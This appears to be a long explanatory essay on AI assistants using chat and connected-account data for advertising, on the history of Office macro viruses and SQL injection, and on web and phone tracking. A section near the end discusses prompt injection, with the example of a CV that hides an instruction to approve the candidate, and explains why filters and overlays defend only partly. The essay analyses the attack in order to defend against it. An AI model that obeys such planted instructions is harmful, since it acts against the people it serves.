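Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to select the posts and ads they see. When it announced the change that October, Meta (2025) said more than 1 billion people used its assistant, Meta AI, each month. According to PPC Land (2025), Meta uses both voice and text chats, along with older signals such as likes and page follows. Someone who asks the assistant to plan a camping trip may therefore see ads for tents on Instagram. Meta left the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of the launch.

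Users elsewhere cannot opt out, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025). Meta automatically excludes conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership (afaqs, *Meta to use AI chat data from 1 billion+ users*). These subjects closely match the categories that European law treats as especially sensitive. Debt, divorce and job searches are not on the list, though many people would hesitate to tell an advertiser about them. Meta also combines data only between accounts that a user has linked, so chats on an unlinked WhatsApp account do not affect ads on Instagram.

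Meta can learn about people through its AI assistant even if they don't use it. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) points out that Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

Meta already used people's activity on other companies' websites and apps to choose ads. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company announced it would also use these records to personalise feeds and its assistant's answers, starting the following month in the United States and several other countries. Users can switch off this personalisation, but Meta continues to collect the data.

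In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate and suspend Meta's use of chatbot conversations for advertising. Meta went ahead on the planned date.

### How ads in ChatGPT work

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, the cheaper paid plan, but not on Plus, Pro or the business and education plans. OpenAI does not show them to accounts it believes belong to people under 18.

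ChatGPT shows labelled ads below its answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the software selects an ad using the current conversation, the user's general location and language, the ad's text, and the advertiser's targeting choices and bid. If personalised ads are on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a person looking for recipes who sees an ad for a meal kit.

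OpenAI does not show ads in conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, or in temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history. It states that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. However, an advertiser sees any messages a user sends it through an ad. Such exchanges may become more common because in September OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

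Users can hide an ad, delete their advertising data or turn off personalisation. If they turn off personalisation, they still see ads based on the current chat. To avoid ads entirely, they can pay for Plus or Pro, or accept fewer free messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers would have to switch to the Free plan to use the second option.

OpenAI's descriptions of the data it uses for ads are not quite consistent. The help page on ads refers to information that "stays within ChatGPT", but OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) also allows the company to use information from advertisers, including a person's purchases, to make ads more relevant. The Keyword reports that in the United States, OpenAI shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners unless users opt out. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a browser. This sharing is consistent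 with OpenAI's promise to keep conversations from advertisers, but a casual reader might assume the promise covers more than it does.

More such links are likely. In October OpenAI announced new partnerships for attribution, which means establishing which ad led to a purchase (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

### Chats, memories and material from connected accounts

The table sets out OpenAI's stated rules for personal accounts. Its row on choosing ads applies only to the Free and Go plans.

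| Use | Chats | Memories | Material from connected accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Allowed until the user deletes them | Allowed until the user deletes them | Allowed where it remains in a chat or memory |
| Human review | Allowed for abuse, support and legal matters; optional for improving models | Probably the same | Allowed as user content, subject to limits from some services |
| Model training | Optional, but on by default | Probably optional | Excluded for material taken directly from Google; optional once it is in an answer |
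| Choosing ads | Allowed for the current chat; optional for past chats | Optional | Unclear |
| Sharing with advertisers | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Sharing with connected apps | Allowed when relevant to a request | Allowed when relevant and Memory is on | Allowed if relevant and the source permits it |

The two "probably" entries are inferences, because OpenAI's general statements about staff access and training refer to users' content without naming memories.

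Deletion usually takes up to 30 days. OpenAI may keep data longer for legal or security reasons, and it does not remove chats that it has already separated from the user's identity for training. Disconnecting an account only stops future access. Existing chats, saved files and memories stay until the user deletes each of them, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

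Authorised staff and outside contractors can read chats for the purposes in the table, and OpenAI logs their access. It advises users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". That advice is hard to follow with a connected mailbox, because the agent chooses which messages to open.

OpenAI does not train its general models directly on data from Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Drive, even if the user has left training on. But it makes exceptions for text that the user pastes in, conversations submitted as feedback, and anything that ChatGPT includes in its answer. The last exception is broad because an answer can repeat much of the source. For example, a summary of an email consists largely of that email's contents, and OpenAI may train on the summary unless the user has turned training off.

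The "unclear" entry is easiest to understand by following one piece of information:

1. A user with Gmail connected asks ChatGPT when their hotel booking in Lisbon begins.
2. ChatGPT finds the confirmation email and answers.
3. ChatGPT may remember the trip, since OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* names connected apps such as Gmail among the sources of memories.
4. The user later asks about something else, and the advertising software consults their memories and past chats.

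OpenAI does not say on its advertising page whether it removes information from a connected account before the fourth step. In its European policy, it counts data from connected services as user content, which it may use for personalised ads if the user consents. But Google forbids outside developers from using Gmail data to serve ads, and OpenAI mentions "Google-specific" limits on memory without describing them. OpenAI may therefore be unable to use Gmail data for ads in this way, but other connected services set their own rules.

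### Why more context is worth more

An assistant that knows about a user's trip can give better advice about it, and an advertiser will pay more to reach someone who is about to travel. In Google's example for Personal Intelligence, its product for connecting accounts to its AI, the assistant recommends a windproof coat because it has found a flight to Chicago in the user's email. The same information could also be used to choose an ad for a coat.

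Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026. In March it said the feature would have no ads for the time being, but that it expected to add them later. Search Engine Journal's *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* describes a change Google made to its privacy policy on 16 October. Google had promised not to use the content of Gmail, Drive or Photos to personalise ads. It now makes an exception for users who choose to share that content with other Google services that carry personalised ads, and it has begun testing such ads.

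Google Search can use summaries, excerpts and inferences from connected accounts to personalise answers, and can use the same information for ads, though Google does not match ads directly to an email. Advertisers cannot read the mailbox, and users can disconnect an app or turn the personalisation off. Google does not offer the feature in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom, according to ETV Bharat's *How To Turn Off Personalised AI* (2026). Still, someone who connected Gmail in January for better answers may find in October that the same connection can influence ads. PromptArmor found a similar problem with connectors whose tools changed after users had approved them.

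OpenAI has reason to follow Meta. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that at the end of August its ads were bringing in money at an annual rate of $1 billion, while ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. That is only about $1 a year per user, though many users had not yet seen an ad. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* reports that advertisers now spend most of their money on ads priced per click. OpenAI's head of ads told the industry that about 20% of queries show a direct intention to buy. If OpenAI is paid per click, it benefits from any data that helps it pick relevant ads, and the receipts and bookings in a user's mailbox would help a great deal.

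Context also makes an assistant harder to leave. ChatGPT users can export their data, and Europeans have a legal right to transfer it. But a new assistant would have to interpret the export, and the user would have to reconnect every account and correct the new system's mistakes. A user who has spent a year teaching an assistant their preferences may therefore accept ads they would have refused at the start.

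### The charge of repeating earlier platforms

Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* responded to the launch of OpenAI's agent, which came before ChatGPT had ads. The campaign group argued that companies will be tempted to make data controls easier to bypass, because these services become more useful with more data. It worried that assistants would create new records about people, share data on an unprecedented scale and store it beyond users' reach. It wanted OpenAI to train on personal chats only if users opted in. It predicted that AI companies would borrow practices from "surveillance capitalism", a business model that profits from recording people's behaviour to predict and influence it.

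Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned when the ads began and criticised them in the New York Times (Workshop Digital, *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads*, 2026). She thought the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles, but feared that the need for revenue would gradually weaken them, as had happened at Facebook.

Part of Privacy International's prediction has come true. Meta and OpenAI now use conversations to personalise ads, and Google is testing the use of connected mail for this. There is no good public evidence for the more serious fears, such as OpenAI selling chats or changing answers to suit an advertiser. An expert cited by Roytburg (2025) also predicts that Meta will design bots to keep people talking. OpenAI has promised not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent, and advertisers pay it per click, which gives it less reason to do so than payment per view would.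 It is hard for outsiders to check whether OpenAI is keeping that promise.

The best reply to the comparison with earlier platforms is that AI companies have other ways to make money. OpenAI also earns revenue from subscriptions, business customers and developers, so it depends less on advertising than Facebook did. But few people pay for an ad-free version. Digiday's article on OpenAI's European plans, Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*, cites a report that about 35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users had Plus or Pro:

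35 ÷ 900 ≈ 3.9%

Paying also does not settle every privacy question, because OpenAI turns training on by default for Plus and Pro as well as for Free.

Business customers get stronger terms. OpenAI does not train on their data by default, and a separate contract governs how it uses that data. But such contracts mainly protect the employer, and on some plans authorised administrators can retrieve employees' conversations. OpenAI also requires its suppliers to use personal data only as OpenAI instructs, but an app that a user connects follows its own terms.

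Processing data on the user's device would limit the provider more directly, because a company cannot train on or review an email it never receives. The offline version of OpenClaw works this way. A device maker could still have the software infer the user's interests locally and send back only the result, so on-device processing does not by itself prevent profiling.

### Purpose limitation and consent in Europe

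Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Reading an email to answer the user's question is one purpose and using it to choose an ad is another, so silently reusing the email for ads is unlawful. The rule restricts a company less if it lists many purposes from the start, although each purpose still needs a legal basis.

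In its European policy, OpenAI relies on three main legal bases for processing personal data. It processes data to answer prompts because its contract with the user requires it. It personalises ads only with consent, which must be informed, specific and freely given. For training and non-personalised ads, it relies on "legitimate interests", which allow a company to process data without consent as long as people's rights do not outweigh the company's interests. People can object to processing on this basis.

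Meta tried two other legal grounds for personalised ads before it turned to consent. It first argued that the ads were part of its contract with users, but regulators rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. It then claimed legitimate interests, but the EU's top court ruled against it that July, and in October regulators banned it from relying on that claim across the bloc. OpenAI started with consent because, as Digiday puts it, its hand was "mostly forced".

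According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, ChatGPT asks users to opt in before it shows them personalised ads. In October, according to OpenAI's help page, personalised ads were not yet available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, although the policy there allowed them.

Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer, told Digiday that users might feel they had to pay to avoid ads. Her objection applies more to ads in general than to profiling, because users can refuse personalisation and still use ChatGPT for free. But even an ad based only on "the current chat" may draw on personal information. If an agent has just summarised a user's inbox, the chat contains that summary, and OpenAI does not say whether its advertising software ignores it.

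### People in someone else's inbox

A user can consent only for themselves, but their mailbox also contains messages from friends, clients and relatives who have not consented and may never have used ChatGPT. For example, a friend might write that she has cancer and needs help with her children, and the user might then ask an agent to find a free afternoon to visit her.

The GDPR does not apply to people's purely personal activities, so the user probably broke no rule by asking. That exemption does not cover the provider, which needs its own legal basis to handle the friend's data. It might rely on legitimate interests to process ordinary details in a message, but health information requires a ground from a shorter list, such as the friend's explicit consent. Using her message to target ads at the user would be even harder to justify, because the user's consent to personalised ads does not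 cover the friend's data.

OpenAI explicitly addresses one such group, the people in a user's phone contacts. If a user connects their contacts, OpenAI uploads the address book, including people who have never used its services, and tells the user if any of them later sign up. For people who appear in emails and files, its European policy offers the general rights to see data, have it deleted and object to its use. A company that gets data from someone other than the person it concerns must normally inform that person, but the GDPR waives this duty where it would take disproportionate effort, and a provider would probably claim this exemption for everyone in a billion users' inboxes. The friend can still object, but only if she knows that an agent read her message, and usually only the user could tell her.

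## Office macros and SQL injection: data that carried commands

Two older kinds of software had a weakness similar to prompt injection. Word documents could contain programs that ran when someone opened the document, and websites could turn a visitor's text into part of a database command. Attackers kept exploiting both weaknesses long after engineers knew how to prevent most of the harm.

### Why documents contained programs

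A macro is a small program inside a document or template. Someone who formats the same report every month can record the steps once and have a macro repeat them. Businesses also used macros for much larger jobs. eWeek's *Why do Hackers Ignore MS Office as an Attack Target?* describes Office as a major development platform for companies and consultants.

Some macros started automatically when a user opened a file, closed it or launched Word. *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer security team, identifies this automatic start as the feature that made macro viruses possible. A stranger's document could run a program on the user's computer without the user asking for it.

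Researchers had discussed this danger since the 1980s, and Harold Highland published a paper about it in 1989. According to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, the first macro virus for Office appeared in December 1994.

The Concept virus brought the problem to public attention in 1995. When a user opened an infected document, the virus copied itself into a template that Word used for every document. It also replaced the "Save As" command, so documents the user saved this way carried the virus and spread it when colleagues shared them.

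The Concept virus did little damage, but it undermined a common safety rule. Until then, viruses had spread only through files containing programs, as The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported on 6 September 1995. A Microsoft manager called Concept "a wake-up call". The company had unknowingly sent the virus to hardware manufacturers on a CD-ROM.

By February 1996 CIAC knew of several more macro viruses, including one that deleted the contents of documents. It warned that documents move around an organisation much more than programs do. Word ran automatic macros by default, and CIAC found this difficult to turn off, partly because one method given in Word's help pages did not work.

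### Melissa

On 26 March 1999 many people received an email with a Word document attached, apparently from someone they knew. If they opened it with macros enabled, the Melissa virus used Microsoft's Outlook program to email an infected document to the first 50 entries in each of their address books. If every recipient had passed it on to 50 new people, three rounds would have produced:

50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 messages

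The real spread was slower, because many recipients did not open the document, did not have Outlook or had already received a copy. It was still fast enough to overload mail servers. The virus's creator, David L. Smith, accepted in a plea agreement that it had caused more than $80 million in damage, and a judge sentenced him to 20 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002)).

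Melissa used a Word macro to control Outlook and send mail, both of which were intended features. It did not exploit any new flaw, according to CERT/CC's *Melissa Macro Virus* (1999), an advisory from a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The virus also lowered Word's macro security setting, so the user would get no warning the next time.

Melissa could also leak private information. It infected Word's template, so it could spread through documents the victim had written. When someone opened one of these, the virus might email that document to 50 people, without anyone having to choose it or want to read it.

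### Warnings that left the decision to users

Microsoft changed how Office handled macros several times. The table simplifies the main settings.

| Version | When a user opened a file with macros |
|---|---|
| Word 6 and Word 95 | Automatic macros ran |
| Word 97 | If the setting was on, a warning let the user disable the macros |
| Word 2000 | By default, Word silently disabled macros without a digital signature |
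| Office 2007 | Office disabled the macros, but showed a warning from which the user could enable them |
| Office for Windows from 2022 | Office blocked macros in files from the internet and offered no button to enable them |

Melissa's victims had to open the attachment and also permit macros to run (CERT/CC, 1999), so a warning about macros could have stopped it. But users learned from the warning only that a document contained macros, which could also be true of a colleague's harmless spreadsheet. Most users had no way to find out what a macro would do.

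Word 2000 no longer let users decide whether to run most unsigned macros, according to an account of its settings that Softpanorama reprints. eWeek later judged that Microsoft had largely stopped attacks on Office.

Office 2007 let users decide again whether to run macros, and *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings* (2021) notes that enabling them now took one click. CERT/CC's *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?* (2016) suggests that Microsoft replaced the older dialog boxes with a warning bar because people tire of dialog boxes and make poor choices, but it criticises the bar for not making the consequences clear.

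Attackers learned to write documents that told readers which button to press, often with an arrow pointing to it and a plausible excuse for pressing it (Sophos' *That didn't last*). A user who was unsure about the warning could therefore find the attacker's explanation in the document.

Emotet, a family of malicious software, began spreading through macros in 2014 and continued until government agencies took down its infrastructure in 2021. CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016) reported a resurgence of macro attacks. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the one-click warning helped attackers.

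### The 2022 default

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Thurrott quotes Microsoft's Kellie Eickmeyer as saying that attackers sent files containing macros to people "who unknowingly enable them". The company began a preview in April, temporarily withdrew the change, and began the main release on 27 July. Customers on the slowest update schedule received the change in January 2023.

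The block depends on a label that Windows attaches to downloads and email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that users can still remove the label by ticking a box in the file's properties. An attacker can tell users to do this too, although removing the label by accident is harder. Office also makes exceptions for macros from trusted publishers, files in trusted folders and files whose macros the user had enabled before the change.

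Administrators could already impose a similar block across their organisations, so the new default mainly protected people whose administrators had not imposed one or who had no administrator.

Almost 27 years passed between the newspaper report about Concept and the main release of the new default. Users had some protection for part of that time because Word 2000 had a strict default setting. It is fairer to criticize Microsoft for replacing that setting with a one-click choice and then taking about 15 years to remove the choice for files from the internet.

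### How text becomes a database command

SQL is the usual language for giving commands to a database. SQL injection is an attack in which text that a user supplies becomes part of such a command.

Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname. A careless program joins its own command to whatever they type. For Smith, a simplified version of the result would be:

`FIND orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

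The quotation marks tell the database where the surname begins and ends. For O'Brien, the same program produces:

`FIND orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe in "O'Brien" as the end of the surname and "Brien" as the next part of the command. Because "Brien" isn't valid there, the database reports an error. An attacker would follow the apostrophe with text that is valid, and might obtain every customer's orders.

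A parameterised query sends the command and the surname separately. The program first gives the database a command with a gap in it:

`FIND orders WHERE surname = ?`

The program then supplies "O'Brien" as the value for the gap. The command's structure is already fixed, so nothing in the surname can change it. If someone types a command into the form, the database searches for a customer whose surname matches that text.

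### Why the flaw outlived its repair

MySQL, a widely used database system, added its version of this fix in June 2004. CISA and FBI's *Eliminating SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Software* (2024) still described SQL injection as "a persistent class of defect" in commercial software.

The two US agencies were responding to attacks in 2023 on a program that organisations used to transfer files. The criminal group Cl0p claimed responsibility. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

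David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a more positive account, writing that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites because a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Both accounts can be true, since a new website may get safe queries automatically from the software its developers use, while an older commercial product still contains code from before those defaults.

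The repair is difficult partly because developers must apply it to each query. If a product contains 2,000 queries and its developers make 99.9% of them safe, two unsafe ones remain, and an attacker may need only one. Unsafe queries also pass ordinary tests, since a developer who tries the order form with "Smith" gets the right answer whether or not the query is safe.

Parameters can stand for values such as a surname, but usually not for parts of the command's structure, such as the column used to sort the results. Developers have to protect those parts in other ways, such as allowing only choices from a fixed list.

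CISA and the FBI asked senior executives to order formal reviews of their companies' code, and advised customers to ask suppliers whether they had done so. The technical fix was already well known, and the agencies were trying to get companies to spend time on it.

### Anderson's economic explanation

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

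His first example was cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they had reason to spend the money well.

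Anderson then applied this reasoning to software. A program becomes more useful as more people adopt it, the first copy costs far more to make than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to produce one dominant seller, so arriving early is very valuable. Anderson therefore considered it rational for a software company to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

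A seller also needs other companies to write programs for its platform. Strict security makes that work harder, so the seller has a reason to leave it out and let users deal with the consequences. Office macros, for example, attracted companies and consultants who built on Office, while the people who opened infected documents paid for the repairs.

Customers often cannot tell which software products are safe, so they cannot reliably choose the safer ones. Anderson illustrates this with a market of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends money on checking its database queries has the same difficulty getting a higher price if customers cannot see the difference.

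Anderson's argument does not explain everything that happened at Microsoft. Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, told staff in his "Trustworthy Computing" memo that when they had to choose between new features and security, "we need to choose security" (quoted in Sinofsky, 2022, *Mega-Scale, Mega-Complexity*). Steven Sinofsky, who used to run the Office business, writes in *ILOVEYOU* that changing the company's software after the ILOVEYOU virus of 2000 was difficult because the change broke Microsoft's own code.

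Stricter defaults could also disrupt customers' work. A company that relied on macros for its monthly accounts might have minded a block more than the small chance of a virus. Even in 2022, Microsoft advised organisations to find out which departments used macros before the change took effect.

Incentives probably explain why suppliers neglected SQL injection risks in old code better than they explain why developers wrote new unsafe queries. Checking thousands of old queries is expensive and gives customers no new feature, but writing a new query safely takes little extra effort.

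### Why prompt injection may have no equivalent repair

Anderson also shows why it helps to remove a whole class of flaws at once. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug:

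10 million ÷ 1 billion = 1%

Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%. Both figures are ten times too high for these assumptions, but correcting them strengthens his point. One solution he suggests is a single fix that removes many bugs at once. A parameterised query does this for injected values, because the developer does not have to predict what an attacker will type.

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a fix like the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands in SQL. The attack got its name in 2022 from its resemblance to SQL injection, and he thinks the comparison misleads experienced security staff into expecting a similar solution. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The model has no equivalent way to keep the CV separate from the recruiter's request.

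He describes detectors, special training and labels around untrusted text as attempts to "overlay" a distinction the model does not have. They can still make attacks harder. He is most sceptical of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and of filters that block known phrases, which an attacker can always reword. He also recommends recording failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may be visible.

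The history of macros supports his argument in a different way. Office stores a macro as code, so it can disable the macro and still display the document. Nobody can disable the instructions in an email and still give a model all of its information, because the same sentence can contain both. "Please send the invoice to our new address" is a request, but it also includes information that the agent may need.

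Some researchers are more hopeful about separating instructions from data. *ASIDE* improved this separation inside the model, which suggests that language models do not inherently lack such a boundary. CaMeL attempts the separation in software outside the model, and David C himself recommends the research behind it as a way to limit damage. Neither is yet as simple and general a fix as a parameterised query, so his practical advice still holds.

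SQL injection peaked after databases had become a core part of many websites, few of which had defenses against it. David C's main worry is that companies are now adding AI to most of their applications in the same way, and that a similar wave of breaches may follow.

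## Tracking on the web and on phones

Online tracking grew as companies used browser and phone features that worked as designed, unlike the attacks that made macros and database queries do things nobody had intended. Advertisers paid more to companies that were better at following people, and that money gave websites and apps a reason to let more companies watch their users.

### From a shopping basket to a profile

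A web server originally treated every request as if it came from a new visitor, so a shop could not easily remember what a customer had put in a basket two pages earlier. In September 1994, Netscape added cookies to its Navigator browser at a customer's request. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website sends to the browser, which returns it whenever it contacts that site again. Kristol (2001), in *HTTP Cookies*, explains that a cookie does not need to contain the user's name. A meaningless number is enough for the site to recognise the same browser.

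A web page can also include material from other companies' servers, and these can set cookies too. Suppose an advertising company places ads on both a news site and a health site:

1. A person opens the news site. The page contains an ad stored on the advertising company's server, and the browser automatically requests it.
2. The server sends the ad with a cookie containing the number 4071.
3. The browser's request also includes the address of the news page, so the company records that visitor 4071 read it.
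4. A week later the person reads about diabetes on the health site. The browser requests another ad from the same company, returning the number 4071 and the address of the new page.
5. The company adds the second visit to the first. If the person ever gives their name to a site that passes it on, the whole record has a name.

The number in this example is a third-party cookie because it comes from a server other than the site the person chose to visit. EchoLeak also relied on browsers automatically loading images from elsewhere.

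### What the 1997 standard advised

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes voluntary technical standards, recognised this danger in February 1996, while the first web advertising networks were still emerging. A year later they published a standard, Kristol and Montulli's *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (1997), which barred browsers from exchanging cookies with an unrelated server when the user had no chance to review the request first. Browsers could offer a setting to override this rule, but the setting had to be off by default. Browsers also had to let users disable cookies completely and see when a site was using them.

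Advertising networks protested that this default threatened their business. The engineers answered that it threatened only the part that depended on tracking people, since networks could still send ads without third-party cookies. After more than three years of argument and delay, the revised standard of October 2000 kept essentially the same privacy rules. In separate guidance, the IETF complained that people were using cookies for unsuitable purposes, including revealing to third parties which sites a user had visited.

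The standard did not settle the matter, because most browsers accepted cookies by default. Kristol cites a study of more than a billion page views in which users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies. Some users may not have minded, but others didn't know about cookies or had no practical way to choose between them. Turning all cookies off would have broken most shopping sites. Advertisers fought over the default because they expected most people to keep it.

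The networks also insisted that their profiles were anonymous. In January 2000 it emerged that DoubleClick, an advertising company that had merged with the database marketer Abacus Direct, had compiled profiles of 100,000 internet users without their knowledge and intended to sell the profiles.

### Auctions and the value of recognising someone

Advertising networks sell space on many sites together. Companies later built exchanges that auction each space separately while the page loads. The exchange sends possible buyers a description of the page and an identifier for the visitor, and the buyers' software bids within a fraction of a second. The winner's ad appears, but the losing bidders have also received the page description and the visitor's identifier.

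A buyer who recognises the visitor can afford to bid more. Suppose a shoe shop makes £20 on each sale, and one in 10,000 unknown visitors will buy after seeing its ad, compared with one in 500 people who recently looked at its shoes. The most it could pay for each ad without losing money would be:

£20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2p for an unknown visitor

£20 ÷ 500 = 4p for a recognised one

These figures are invented, but they show why tracking and revenue grew together. Higher bids encourage sites to allow more trackers, and a tracker on more sites recognises more people.

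Browsers return a cookie only to the company that set it, so the exchange may identify a visitor as 4071 while a bidder identifies the same person as 88. The companies match these numbers through cookie syncing, in which one includes its number in a web address that the browser then requests from the other. They can then combine their records on their own servers, where outsiders cannot observe the process.

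### A measurement of one million websites

In January 2016, Englehardt and Narayanan (2016) measured the extent of web tracking in *Online Tracking*. Their software controlled an ordinary Firefox browser, opened the homepages of the million most popular sites on a public ranking, and recorded the requests, cookies and scripts. The software loaded 917,261 of the homepages.

They found more than 81,000 third parties on at least two sites. Only 123 of these, about 0.15%, were on more than 1% of sites. Google owned the five most common and 12 of the top 20. Six companies, including Google, Facebook and Amazon, each reached more than 10% of sites, so only a few companies could follow a person across much of the web.

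Some third parties only supply fonts or videos, so Englehardt and Narayanan counted a third party as a tracker only where a popular blocking list would have stopped it. This method probably misses some trackers. News sites had the most trackers, while sites run by governments, universities and non-profits had few. The researchers suggest that publishers who give articles away without outside funding feel more pressure to earn money from each page view.

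Cookie syncing was normal among the largest companies. Of the 50 most common third parties, 45 shared at least one cookie with another company. The most widely shared cookie reached 82 other companies, which together were present on 752 of the top 1,000 sites. The method could not distinguish deliberate from accidental sharing, but a company that receives an identifier by accident can still use it.

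Users could protect themselves fairly well by blocking third-party cookies. When the researchers turned on this setting in Firefox, only 0.4% of sites still set a third-party cookie, and the average number of third parties per site fell from 17.7 to 12.6. However, 14,371 sites used canvas fingerprinting, which leaves no cookie to delete. The site has the browser draw an image and identifies the device from tiny differences in the result.

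These figures understate the tracking a real visitor would have encountered, because the software did not log in, scroll or go beyond the homepage. When it opened four more pages on each of the top 10,000 sites, the average number of third parties rose from 22 to 34. The results are also ten years old, so they are more useful as a record of how tracking developed than as a description of the web today.

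### Phones: one identifier and many sensors

Phone apps do not share a browser's cookies. Instead, developers build in tracking libraries, ready-made code that measures how people use an app or shows them ads. A library that appears in many apps can track a person across them, as the ad does across the news and health sites.

Apple and Google made tracking easier by giving each phone an advertising identifier, a random number that apps could read. A company with a code library in both a game and a shopping app would receive the same number from each, so it could tell that they had the same user without cookie syncing.

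Phones also held more data to collect, because they have location sensors, cameras and microphones, store contacts and messages, and go almost everywhere with their owners. App stores let unfamiliar developers reach these owners quickly. By July 2011 Google's store had more than 250,000 apps, which people had downloaded over six billion times. According to *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), Google did not review or restrict these apps, but relied on permissions to warn users what each one could do.

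Android showed its permission screen once, just before installation. An app might request internet access, the user's location and their contacts, and the user had to accept the whole list or not install the app. They could not let a map app use their location but deny it access to their contacts.

### Permission screens that few people read

Felt and colleagues tested whether these screens worked. They surveyed 308 Android users online, then watched 25 people install an app in a laboratory and asked them what they had seen. The researchers did not reveal that they worked in security until the end, so that participants would not act more carefully than usual.

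In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 laboratory participants who had installed an app without help before, 4 (17%) looked, 10 knew about permissions but did not look, and 10 had never noticed them. Three of those who knew about permissions said they had stopped checking them. People saw a warning for about 90% of apps, whether or not anything was wrong.

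Many people who did read the screen would have misunderstood it. Each survey respondent answered questions about three permissions, and only 8 of 302 (under 3%) got all three right. Just 11% fully understood that "Full Internet access" let an app both send information to its own server and load ads. The scoring was strict, though, and 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. Even experts found the system hard to understand. Felt and colleagues had written their question about the camera before they discovered that any app could view or edit the user's photos without permission.

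The permission screens helped a minority of users. One in five laboratory participants could describe a time when they had canceled an installation because of permissions, and some people learned about suspicious requests from other users' reviews.

In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission recommended that phone platforms ask users for access to sensitive data when an app is about to use it. The recommendations were not law, but *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) reports that Apple and Google followed many of them. Android began asking this way in 2015. People can judge a request for the camera much more easily when they have just pressed a button to take a picture.

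### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, apps on iPhones have had to ask before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app cannot read the phone's advertising identifier, but the user can still use the app. Previously, tracking was on unless the user found a setting to turn it off. Early estimates suggested between 60% and 95% of people refused when asked.

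Kollnig and colleagues compared two versions of 1,759 apps from the UK store, one from before the new rules and one updated to comply with them. For the 1,685 apps they could run, they recorded what each version sent in its first 30 seconds, before anyone touched the screen. They allowed use of the identifier on the phone running the older versions, and opted out of tracking for every app on the phone running the newer ones.

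| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent Apple's advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| Average number of tracking libraries in an app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Apps that sent the version of its operating system | 79.9% | 86.9% |
| Apps that sent the phone's name | 2.5% | 4.2% |

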